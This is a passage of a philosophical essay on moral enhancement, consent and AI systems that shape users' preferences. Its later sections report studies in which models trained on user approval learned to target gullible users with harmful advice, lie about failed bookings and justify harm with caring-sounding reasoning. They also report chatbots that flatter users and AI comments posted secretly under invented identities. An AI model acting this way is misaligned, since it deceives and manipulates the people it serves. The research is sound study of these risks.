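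Some invented numbers show why volunteers might not be enough. Suppose a hundred people could each make a deadly virus, and each has a 1 percent chance of releasing it. The chance that at least one of them releases it is about 63 percent. If millions of harmless people take a perfect moral enhancement, that chance doesn't change. If half of the hundred volunteer to take it, the chance falls to about 40 percent. If ninety were compelled to take it, the chance would still be just under 10 percent, and people planning mass murder are likely to be good at avoiding compulsory treatment.

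John Harris objects that moral bioenhancement would take away our freedom to do wrong, which he calls the freedom to fall, after Milton. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes his opposition to measures that "make the freedom to do immoral things impossible" instead of giving people reasons not to do them. He also doubts that drugs would work. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he argues that the only reliable methods are old ones, such as education and parental supervision, and general improvements in people's thinking. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* quotes a passage in which he says that someone who claims to act morally must be able to give reasons, and that "I just felt like it" isn't one. Morality may even require people to hurt an attacker when they would rather not, and a pill that made them gentler wouldn't help them recognize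 those cases.

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu answer the worry that moral enhancement would reduce freedom with a dilemma. If people can be free even when prior causes fully determine what they do, enhancement doesn't reduce their freedom, because it only makes those causes lead them more often to do what they think is good. If people are free only because nothing fully determines what they do, no enhancement can be completely effective, and some freedom will always remain.

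This may be a good answer to a question about free will, but it doesn't help someone the state has drugged. The same dilemma would show that Owen lost no freedom when his friend put a drug in his coffee. Owen complained that the decision was his to make, and a citizen could make the same complaint whether or not determinism is true.

Persson and Savulescu also imagine a God Machine, a supercomputer that predicts people's decisions and blocks any decision to do something morally atrocious. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they reply to Harris that it would leave people with extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims justifies the limits it imposes. The machine blocks actions without changing the desires behind them. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that restricting only what people can do isn't moral enhancement by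 Douglas's definition, because they could keep all their immoral motives. If the aim is to protect victims, leaving motives alone is an advantage, since blocking a murder takes less from the would-be murderer than rewriting his values.

Vojin Rakić thinks moral enhancement should be voluntary. In *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias* (2014), he criticizes Harris for relying too much on cognitive enhancement and the other side for a bias toward survival at any cost. Rakić and Ćirković, in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement* (2021), add that illiberal ways of saving humanity already do people "a degree of existential harm" by taking away their freedom. That is a reason to count lost freedom as a serious harm, but it doesn't show that the harm is greater than the extinction of everyone who might have enjoyed that freedom.

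Voluntary enhancement avoids the objection that somebody else has taken over a person's motives, and it largely answers Harris's worry about the freedom to fall. As Douglas says of Smith, there may be nothing wrong with a restriction that a person chooses for himself. But a volunteer can take a pill that doesn't work, or one that makes him worse. Harris raises both possibilities. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, replies that they show only that altering emotions directly is sometimes wrong, though he concedes that someone might develop the danger of moral decline into a more troubling objection.

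A voluntary scheme also does little to solve Mill's problem. A government could attract more volunteers with lower taxes or help with school fees, but it would mostly attract people who need the money. Their consent, like Nora's for $1,000, would be weak evidence of what they value.

### Who wants to be more moral?

For *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), the psychologists Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people how much they wanted to change various traits in themselves. They also asked 958 people who knew them well how much they wanted those 800 to change. Both groups showed less desire for change in traits such as honesty, compassion and fairness than in traits less related to morality, such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness, even after the researchers allowed for how much of each trait the 800 already had. Only 3 percent of the 800 put general moral improvement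 in their top three from a list of 21 goals.

These results support Mill only in part. People generally wanted to improve more on the traits where they were weaker, but this tendency was weaker for moral traits. A dishonest person may therefore want to be more honest, but not as reliably as a disorganized person wants to be tidier.

Sun and Berman (2025), in *What's In It for Me?*, tested explanations in four studies with British participants, who saw fewer faults in their morals than in their other traits. They thought becoming more moral would make them better off, but expected other improvements to do more for their happiness and goals. They didn't think moral traits were harder to change. Berman adds in London Business School's *What's in it for me?* that admitting to a moral failing "requires a life reevaluation", unlike admitting to being disorganized. Leach and Iyer (2023), in a review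 of research on moral self-improvement, similarly suggest that wanting to improve clashes with wanting to see oneself as having been good all along.

In four studies, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, asked young, healthy people which of their own traits they would enhance with a drug. Participants were much more reluctant to alter traits they thought fundamental to their identity, such as kindness, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. Their moral views about an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it.

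This reluctance disappeared when an advertising slogan described a drug as *enabling* a person's fundamental self instead of *enhancing* it. That should worry anyone who relies on a customer's request, because the request may depend on the seller's wording. If Walter would take a pill that "lets the real you through" but refuse the same pill when told it "makes you kinder", his doctor should describe its effects without either phrase and ask again.

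None of these studies involved an actual request, and most people who say they don't want to be more moral have never had an experience bad enough to make them reconsider. But the studies suggest that Walter is unusual. His request is also evidence that he isn't the person Mill had in mind, because someone who didn't care about his apprentices at all would have little reason to make it.

### How can someone ask for a value they don't have?

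Walter doesn't yet care about his apprentices, so he can't fully see what would be good about caring. If he could, he would already be close to caring about them. The philosopher Agnes Callard discusses this problem in her book *Aspiration* (2018). She uses "aspiration" to mean the process of working toward valuing something new.

One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. A symphony still tends to put her to sleep, so she may promise herself some chocolate for staying awake to the end. The chocolate isn't her real reason for listening, but she can't listen for the sake of the music's value either, because she only dimly senses it. Callard says that the student acts on a *proleptic* reason, which has two sides. One side appeals to what she already cares about, such as chocolate, a grade or her teacher's good opinion. The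 other is the value she hopes to learn to see. She knows that her present reason is inadequate and expects to have a better one later. A classmate who only wants an easy grade may do the same homework, but he doesn't expect to find a better reason, because he already understands everything he is after.

Walter could begin in the same way. He admires the foreman who trained him and would like a quieter building site, so he learns what worries his apprentices and stays to help one of them redo a bad joint. He knows that wanting quiet is a poor reason to be kind. If all goes well, he gradually notices that the apprentice is frightened of him, and begins to care about that more than the noise.

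Walter already has a faint and imperfect view of something worth caring about, and each step lets him check whether he was right about it. His reasoning differs from the kind Harman criticizes, in which someone argues that he should change because he will be glad afterwards.

Suppose Walter could take one pill to weaken his temper and another to make him care about the apprentices overnight. The pill for his temper fits Callard's account quite well. Like the student's chocolate, it would help him keep going while he learns, but he would still have to do the learning. With the other pill, he would wake up with the value without having worked toward it or ever seen why it was worth having. Douglas's Smith takes only the first sort of pill, which is partly why his case looks so harmless.

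The overnight change could still be an improvement. Douglas describes a neo-Nazi who goes to an anti-Semitic rally, is unexpectedly sickened by his fellow protesters, and comes away with much less aversion to Jews. He didn't aspire to this, and his reasons for going were racist, but his motives are better than they were. Likewise, the apprentices might be better off if a drug made Walter kind, though he would have less claim to that kindness as his own achievement.

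An adviser is easier to fit in, because people who aspire to something nearly always depend on teachers. But a student who can't yet hear what is good in a symphony also can't tell a good music teacher from a bad one, and Walter has the same difficulty with advisers. A bad one could lead him, in small steps that seem sensible, toward being merely polite or toward despising everyone who still loses their temper.

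It also affects what Walter can consent to. Nora could name the craving she wanted to lose, but Walter can't describe in advance a kind of caring he has never felt. He would do better to agree to the next few steps rather than the whole change, and to decide again once he understands the change a little better.

### Drugs and practice

No drug is known to make people more moral in general. In 2008, Douglas cited genetic and chemical clues about aggression, and brain scans that linked race aversion to the amygdala, which helps regulate emotion. He called this understanding "early" and used it to predict what might become possible. *Personality Change*, a chapter from a psychology textbook, reports that the antidepressant fluoxetine makes many people more outgoing and less anxious, and that one dose of psilocybin under medical supervision can increase openness to experience for a year or more.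 Neither change is clearly a moral one, and being less anxious might make Walter shout more.

There is better evidence for practice. Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing Personality Traits with the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention*, ran a randomized trial of a smartphone app called PEACH with 1,523 people in Switzerland. Each participant chose one of the "Big Five" personality traits to increase or decrease. For three months, a chatbot sent them information, small tasks, feedback and encouragement. Allemand, Olaru and colleagues (2024), in *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention*, explain the theory behind the app, which is meant to make people aware of the gap between who they are and who they want to be, build on their strengths, help them understand themselves, and get them to practice new behavior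 until it becomes a habit.

Participants reported changing in the direction they had chosen, and their friends, relatives and partners confirmed this to some extent. The figures below are in standard deviations.

| Who rated the change | People who wanted more of a trait | People who wanted less of a trait |
|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.52 | −0.58 |
| People close to them | 0.35 | −0.22 (not statistically significant) |

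The changes were still there three months after the program ended. But the control group waited only one month before starting the program, so by then there was no untreated group for comparison. Many people also dropped out. Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022) found in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* that only 552 of the 1,523 completed the questionnaire at the end of the program, and only 157 were still answering a year later. Those who stayed may well have been the ones for whom the program was working.

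Some of the change may come from wanting it. *Change Goals Robustly Predict Trait Growth* pools twelve studies with 2,238 people and reports that those who strongly wanted to become more extraverted or emotionally stable were likely to grow by about 0.16 standard deviations more than others. This effect is modest and smaller than the changes people reported with the app.

The trial is also only indirect evidence about becoming good. About three quarters of the participants wanted to be less prone to negative emotions, more conscientious or more outgoing. The trait closest to morality is agreeableness, which includes compassion and respect for others. Among the 874 people who gave at least one weekly report, 57 chose to become less agreeable, and fewer chose to become more agreeable. Perhaps the 57 were tired of giving in to people, and wanting to stop needn't be a moral failing. Even among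 people who wanted to be more conscientious, Olaru and colleagues found that productiveness and organization increased but responsibility didn't.

Practice appeals to Walter because he has to take part. He can skip any task that seems wrong to him, and the program ends if he stops. Nobody could enroll another person in the app, such as a husband they found difficult. Participants also had to be adults who wanted to change a trait, had passed a mental health screening and weren't in psychiatric treatment.

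### Advisers that recommend and advisers that ask

Walter could also ask an AI system how to treat his apprentices. It could tell him what to do, or question him as Socrates did, so that he works out his own answer. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that scholars favor the second approach because it encourages people to examine their assumptions and develop their own judgment.

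Recommendations can influence people without teaching them anything. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), 1,269 people read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice swayed their judgments whether or not it came with an argument. If Walter follows advice that gives him no reasons, he may treat an apprentice better one day without knowing what to do the next. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's similar point about intelligence, that AI can more easily help people act *as if* they had an ability than help them to have it.

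Longer conversations can affect people's moral judgments for at least two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, each person discussed the dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or for whatever would produce the most well-being overall, then judged them again. People moved toward their chatbot's view. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much they favored rules and by 0.98 in how much they favored good consequences. Two weeks later, without further conversation, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

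People answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered what they concluded. But a second experiment found that such shifts carried over to people's opinions about social policies. Nobody in these studies had asked to become more attached to rules or to consequences, and the researchers chose the direction of the change.

An adviser who asks questions can still steer the person answering them. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. The researchers instructed a chatbot to shift some of these ratings by using questions and comparisons. It argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above 5 on the nine-point scale, and for strictness if the rating was below 5. Among the 26 people whose ratings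 it tried to move in both directions, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Two weeks later the ratings had moved slightly further, to 4.7 and 7.0. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

The chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but the study would have been more convincing if the chatbot had sometimes pushed people away from the middle. The researchers also conclude that participants didn't notice the influence, because they found both chatbots about equally likable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the persuader.

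A chatbot that isn't told to push people may have the opposite fault. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) told participants that they might win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and others got no advice. Participants rated the AI as far more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. But those who talked to the AI gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to a person and £30.40 for those who got no advice. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

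The AI affirmed what the person was doing in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. When the researchers asked the same model directly what it would do with the money, it gave all £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 tries. In conversation, it adapted to the people it was talking to and suggested an average donation of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. People who want to hear that they are already good enough will enjoy such an adviser, and Sun and Berman's findings suggest that may be most of us.

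These results don't contradict those of the other two experiments. Lyu and Teng designed chatbots to pull people in a set direction and measured their opinions, whereas Maier left the direction open and measured what people did with money. No one in any of the experiments asked for help in becoming better and then received it. *Robots in the moral loop*, published in November 2025, notes that most of the evidence on artificial moral advisers comes from single laboratory encounters, which are a poor guide to what a year of daily advice would do.

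Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, compared different characters for a chatbot discussing six moral situations. A Socratic questioner better prompted reflection on existential dilemmas, a "guardian angel" gave the best emotional support in medical crises, and a model of virtue did best overall. So the Socratic style may not suit every problem. In *Bridging ancient wisdom and cognitive engagement*, people who used a chatbot based on a classical text understood its moral concepts better than people who were only passively exposed to them, but so did people who simply read. Neither a good dialogue nor a better understanding of moral concepts is enough to make someone a better person, since Walter could understand patience and still throw a hammer.

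An AI adviser can also change over the years that someone relies on it. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Walter might agree to one adviser's influence and later find that an update has replaced it with one with different views. For his request to cover that influence, he would need to know which way the adviser leans and when that changes.

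### Who decides whether it worked?

Suppose Walter practices for six months and thinks he has become a much better man. His apprentices say that he is quieter but still doesn't listen to them. His wife thinks he has gone soft, because he no longer stands up to his brother. Before he started, Walter told his friend that he wanted to stop shouting but didn't want to become a pushover.

The people around Walter have the best view of his conduct. In the Swiss trial, people close to the participants noticed less change than the participants themselves did. Participants may have flattered themselves, or they may have felt real changes that nobody else could see yet. This gap between the reports matters more for a moral change than for a change in anxiety. Walter would get what he wanted if he felt less anxious, even if nobody noticed, but it is doubtful that he would if he felt kinder and no apprentice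 noticed.

But other people have interests of their own, and an old friend can be attached to someone's faults. His brother may have preferred the Walter who shouted and then lent him money to make up for it, and an employee may call any boss who stops checking her work "better". In Sun and Goodwin's study, people who knew the participants wanted them to change in similar ways, but less than the participants did.

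Walter's original request determines what his friend was allowed to do. If the friend encouraged him to give in to his brother, the friend went beyond that request, even if Walter is now proud of being so easygoing. Walter now decides whether to continue, and he can revise the old limit if he understands why he set it and has a reason to think it was a mistake. His satisfaction alone is weaker evidence, since the change may have produced it.

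Approving of the change doesn't make it a moral improvement. The people in Lyu's experiment moved in different directions depending on the chatbot they happened to get, and each group might have felt wiser. But both groups can't have been right about the dilemmas they ended up disagreeing on. Even widespread agreement wouldn't prove much. If Huckleberry Finn had lost his sympathy for Jim, he and most of his neighbors would have called it progress, and only Jim would have objected.

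So Walter's friend should make sure to ask the apprentices, who have the most to lose if the change is a bad one, and they should be able to answer without Walter finding out who said what. If they say he still frightens them, the help hasn't worked yet, however much better he feels. If they are happier but his wife is right about his brother, Walter has improved in one way and lost something in another, and he can work on the second problem next. He is more likely to fix it if he got this far by practice, because he will know which habits he changed and can change one back.

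## How should AI systems treat requests to change what a user wants?

Walter's friend can ask the apprentices whether Walter has improved, but a company that makes an AI assistant mostly asks the user, often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. If the assistant has changed what the user likes, those ratings partly reflect tastes that came from the assistant.

Computer scientists have tried to state this problem precisely. Developers train many AI systems to maximize a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much people are assumed to want them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that developers normally write these formulas as if a person's wants were fixed. In their model, wants can change, including through the system's actions, so the developer has to choose which wants to use for scoring.

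### Which preferences should count?

Suppose Priya lets an assistant pick her films for ten weeks. Her tastes are broad and hard to satisfy, and she rates the service 6 out of 10 each week. The assistant could instead show her only car chases. She would rate that 3 for the first two weeks, but from the third week on her tastes would be simpler and she would rate it 9. The table shows the sum of the ten weekly ratings.

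| Tastes used for scoring | Ordinary service | Simplifying her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tastes | 60 | 30 |
| Tastes at the time | 60 | 78 |
| Final tastes | 60 | 90 |

The car chases score 2 × 3 + 8 × 9 = 78 if each week is judged by her tastes at the time, and 10 × 9 = 90 if every week, including the two she disliked, is judged by her final tastes. Only her initial tastes favor leaving her alone.

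Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems come closest to using people's current tastes, because a click records what someone likes at that moment. They liken the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to using people's final tastes, because people rate a reply after it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

How far ahead a system plans also matters. Over *n* weeks, simplifying Priya's tastes earns 6 + 9(*n* − 2) and the ordinary service earns 6*n*, so simplifying earns more only when *n* is greater than 4. A developer could protect her by making the system plan only a month ahead. But planning over a short period encourages other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a click today and loses the user's trust later, and a system that ignores later weeks has no incentive to avoid it.

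Scoring by initial tastes has its own faults. If a friend introduced Priya to silent films, an assistant that still scored by her old tastes would get a higher score by drawing her back to what she used to watch. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that scored by his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

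They compare eight scoring rules and find that each either encourages influence people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious rule allows a system to act only if the result would be at least as good as having no system, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. A drinker could come to have the preferences of a Friday night craving, and by those preferences any effective help would probably be worse than none, so the rule would block treatment.

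None of the eight rules accounts for requests. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences in their model can't directly evaluate a move from one set of preferences to another, as someone does when they want to want alcohol less. They also show that changing the story behind an example, while keeping its numbers, can make the same influence look sinister or welcome. A developer therefore can't tell from the scores whether a user has agreed to the influence. If Priya had said, "I'm exhausted after work, help me enjoy undemanding films," the table would be identical, but few people would object to the 78.

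### Setting a limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, assume that AI systems will inevitably shape people's preferences and propose a limit on how far and how fast. They compare the preferences a user can be expected to have with the system to those the user would have under some baseline, such as having no system. If Δ(*t*) is the gap between the two at time *t*, the system must satisfy two conditions:

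- Δ(*t*) never exceeds a fixed maximum.
- The sum of all the gaps, Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*), stays within a total budget.

The maximum doesn't limit the speed of change, although they intend it to. Suppose a drinker's craving would stay at 8 out of 10 without help. One assistant lowers it to 4 overnight, and another lowers it by half a point a week for eight weeks. The largest gap from 8 is 4 in both cases, so a maximum of 4 allows both. To limit speed, a developer would have to restrict how much the gap can grow each week.

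The budget works poorly for changes that last. With the slower assistant, the gaps add up to 18 over the first eight weeks, and each later week adds another 4, so the total reaches 66 by week 20. If the budget were 66, the drinker could then stay within it only if the craving came back, even though the assistant had done nothing new for three months.

The choice of baseline matters most, and Kanwal and Tran leave it open. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for an educational system. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough in cases such as addiction, where a person's existing path may already be harmful. But if the baseline is what a good counselor would achieve, an assistant that matched the counselor's results would have a gap of zero, even if it worked in secret on someone who had never asked for help.

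A request could supply part of the missing baseline. The developer could measure changes in the desire the user named against the change they asked for, and changes in everything else against what would have happened without the assistant. Reducing Nora's craving for wine would then use none of the budget, but dulling her interest in cooking would use some.

Kanwal and Tran would also require that the user, looking back at the end of the period, doesn't reject what happened. This is a sensible extra check, but the user would be judging with preferences the system has already changed, so it can't replace a limit on the change.

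### Training on approval

A system can learn to influence people without any developer intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it. The model had already been through safety training and gave sound advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it was urging users to give in.

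The researchers then changed the setup so that only 2 percent of the users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from character traits, such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding conversations from safety training did little, even when they made up three quarters of the data. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. In a setting where the chatbot booked travel and the booking tool failed, this stopped it from lying that the booking had gone through, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

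When the researchers had the therapy model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This doesn't prove that the model had a motive, because written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's reply. But it does mean a developer can't rely on a caring explanation as a sign that the model is treating the user well.

The therapy users already wanted the drugs, so the model encouraged an existing desire. Another setting comes closer to changing what people want. Users who weren't sure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked the chatbot for advice. It learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them much more likely to go ahead. Users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings, a setup that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. No real people took part in any of these experiments, so they show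 what training on approval can produce but not how often it happens.

### What real users approve of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace users' value judgments with Claude's, or hand value-laden decisions over to Claude. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these problems. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

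The conversations about value judgments matter most here. Users asked whether they had been wrong in a quarrel or whether a partner was manipulative, Claude gave a confident verdict, and users rarely disputed it. Nobody had asked for new standards for judging a relationship. Sharma and colleagues found no case in this sample where a user's standards had clearly changed in this way. However, their method could detect such a case only if the user recognized the problem and said so in the same conversation, and someone who hadn't noticed their values shifting would have no reason to do that.

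The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, often because they regretted it. One group regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them and made comments such as "it wasn't me." But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, so disapproval seems to depend on users noticing that something has gone wrong.

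These figures don't show that users prefer the harmful part of a reply, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful one. In a separate test, a model Anthropic had trained to predict good replies neither strongly favored nor strongly discouraged the problematic ones. That is better than rewarding them, but it offers users little protection.

### Arguments people had asked for

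Members of Change My View, a forum on Reddit, post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They award a "delta" to any reply that succeeds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there. Some were written under invented identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counselor. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to infer the poster's age, gender and politics from earlier posts. In a draft, they reported that the AI comments won deltas at three to six times the human rate.

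When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, many members were furious, and the researchers decided not to publish. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI, so members who asked to have their minds changed were asking other people, speaking honestly about themselves, and had not agreed to be persuaded by a machine with a made-up past. Moreover, any change of mind was a change of opinion, which may not affect what a person wants.

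Surveys don't yet show how many people would accept such influence if an AI system were open about it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of them requested, at 49 percent. The study's category for AI influencing users also included AI being biased, so complaints about manipulation and political slant would be counted together. Respondents also had to raise the subject themselves, in two to five sentences, so someone who didn't mention influence may still object to it.

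More usefully, they observed that people often distinguished between what an AI system should do by default and what it should do on request. A simple choice between two replies can't record that distinction, so a developer who trains on such choices may lose it.

### Legal and company rules

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques." The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that secretly talked Owen out of drinking might be legal under this article, because it would be hard to show that quitting had significantly harmed him.

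A recital, which helps courts interpret the Act, says the ban shouldn't affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, if it follows medical standards. It gives "explicit consent" as an example of such a standard. A clinic could rely on this exception if it used a chatbot to treat patients' cravings with their agreement. A general assistant isn't providing medical treatment, but it shouldn't need the exception if it helps openly.

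OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults in the first version. Taken literally, that would discourage an assistant from helping a drinker reconsider how much to value wine. In a later version, OpenAI (2025) promised not to allow the use of its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy."

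OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced another revision in October 2026. The company wants its models to use judgment when their instructions don't explicitly address a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five values is human agency, which means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves." A new subsection of the Model Spec explains how a model should use memories and other context to understand a user's intentions.

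These principles fit the drinker's request well on Monday, when the instruction and the intention agree. On Friday night the two may differ, and remembering Monday's request could support either obeying the new instruction or questioning it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

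Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise "bypass someone's rational agency." It also tells Claude to suspect that something has gone wrong if it is influencing a person in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This disclosure test handles requested changes better than the first rule. Suppose a drinker asks an assistant to mention the pleasures of being sober now and then, without announcing that it is doing so. Such remarks might work without much reasoning on the drinker's part, but the assistant can disclose the plan beforehand and admit to it whenever asked.

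The constitution also accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. But if Claude has already changed the person's values, they may endorse the reliance only because of that change. Other appeals to endorsement have the same problem.

### The drinker asks an assistant

Suppose the drinker types "Help me stop wanting to drink" on Monday evening. The assistant should respond helpfully straight away, but it needs to know what kind of help the drinker wants. It could ask, "Do you want to drink less, or do you want the craving itself to fade?" One question is enough to begin with, because someone who has just admitted to a problem shouldn't have to answer a long list of them.

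The assistant should also ask how much the person drinks and whether they have ever felt ill after stopping. People who drink heavily every day can have seizures if they stop suddenly, so they need a doctor's advice first. The assistant can describe naltrexone, but a doctor would have to discuss whether to use it and prescribe it.

The drinker should then choose the means. An assistant might check in every evening, suggest something else to do, or refuse to add wine to a grocery order. None of these would change the drinker's values much. It could also argue regularly that drinking isn't worthwhile, or choose recipes and films that make sobriety look attractive. These methods could change how much the drinker values long dinners with wine, so the assistant should explain that and ask for separate permission. If the drinker says only "do whatever works," it should start with the evening check-ins.

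The limits should cover more than alcohol. An assistant that remembers months of conversations could easily start treating every party as a threat and every old friend as a bad influence. If the drinker wants to keep those friends, the assistant should record that and bring it up when they next review the plan. It should also agree on an end date with the drinker and stop then unless the drinker renews the request. The drinker should be able to end it earlier with one plain sentence, such as "Stop trying to change how I feel about drinking."

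The assistant can't see whether a person has the capacity to consent. It can't give a breath test, as the Copenhagen researchers could, and spelling and typing don't reliably show whether someone is drunk. The drinker's husband may also be dictating the request. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, but those signs came from what users chose to reveal.

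The assistant can ask the drinker whether they have had anything to drink tonight and whether anyone else wants them to do this, and it can ask them to describe the plan in their own words. These questions are not a clinical assessment, and the assistant shouldn't present them as one. To make its uncertainty matter less, it can start with help that the drinker can end at any moment, and ask again on another day before attempting anything that might change their values. If the drinker mentions suicide or sounds physically unwell, getting them urgent help comes before any discussion of the plan.

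### "Forget what I said on Monday"

At 11:40 on Friday night, the drinker writes, "Forget what I said on Monday. Order me a bottle of wine." Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. They use the case to show that it is unclear what the assistant should do. Separating three things the drinker might want makes this clearer.

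If a user asks the assistant to stop trying to change their desires, it should stop at once, without asking for a reason. Stopping does little harm, since the drinker can resume the attempt on Saturday. The assistant shouldn't keep slipping in remarks about clear heads, even if it expects the drinker to be grateful for them.

If the drinker asks the assistant to get the wine after agreeing on Monday that it would refuse, refusing is more like keeping the cupboard locked than like changing what they want. The assistant can mention Monday's request once and ask, "Have you changed your mind, or is tonight just hard?" As with the cupboard, it can refuse if the drinker still thinks the wine would be a mistake, and should give way if they have reconsidered. The drinker might lie, and the assistant will sometimes be wrong, so there is good reason to agree beforehand on something mild, such as a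 half-hour delay.

A user may ask the assistant to change their desires back. Late at night, during a craving, the drinker might say, "Convince me that I don't have a problem." The assistant should stop influencing the drinker immediately if asked, but this is a request for a new kind of influence, so the assistant can wait to discuss it until morning, when the drinker may be calmer.

If the drinker wrote on Monday that they wanted to remember putting their children to bed, and asked the assistant to remind them of this, it may do so once. If they never asked, mentioning the children at midnight to make the drinker feel guilty would be manipulative, even though the facts are accurate.

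An assistant trained mainly on thumbs-up ratings would be poorly prepared for this conversation. At 11:40, agreeing to the wine would probably earn a better rating than reminding the drinker of Monday, and nobody asks for another rating on Saturday morning. A developer could ask for one, but should treat it as only part of the evidence, for the same reasons that a friend shouldn't rely on thanks alone.

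### When should an assistant refuse?

There is a good case for doing what users ask. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that the company doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be judging moral questions very broadly. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that adapting to individual users respects their freedom to define their own values, though it lists manipulation and values becoming locked in among the dangers. Refusing can also leave people without help, since someone too ashamed to see a doctor may be willing to ask an assistant.

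The case for caution rests on how an AI assistant differs from a friend. A friend who pushes too hard affects one person, but a fault in an assistant can push millions of people in the same direction. The company that makes the assistant may profit when people use it more. The assistant may also have a lot of information about the user, who knows very little about how the company trained it.

For the drinker, these considerations mostly support the same conduct. The assistant should pursue the aim the drinker chose, stop when told to, and be cautious about methods and side effects. The considerations conflict when the request itself looks harmful. Sharma and colleagues describe users who called the AI "Master" and asked it to command, control or punish them. They don't consider deference harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose relationships in which someone else has authority. But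 an assistant should refuse to make a user more obedient to it, however clearly the user consents, because doing so would weaken the user's ability to end the arrangement.

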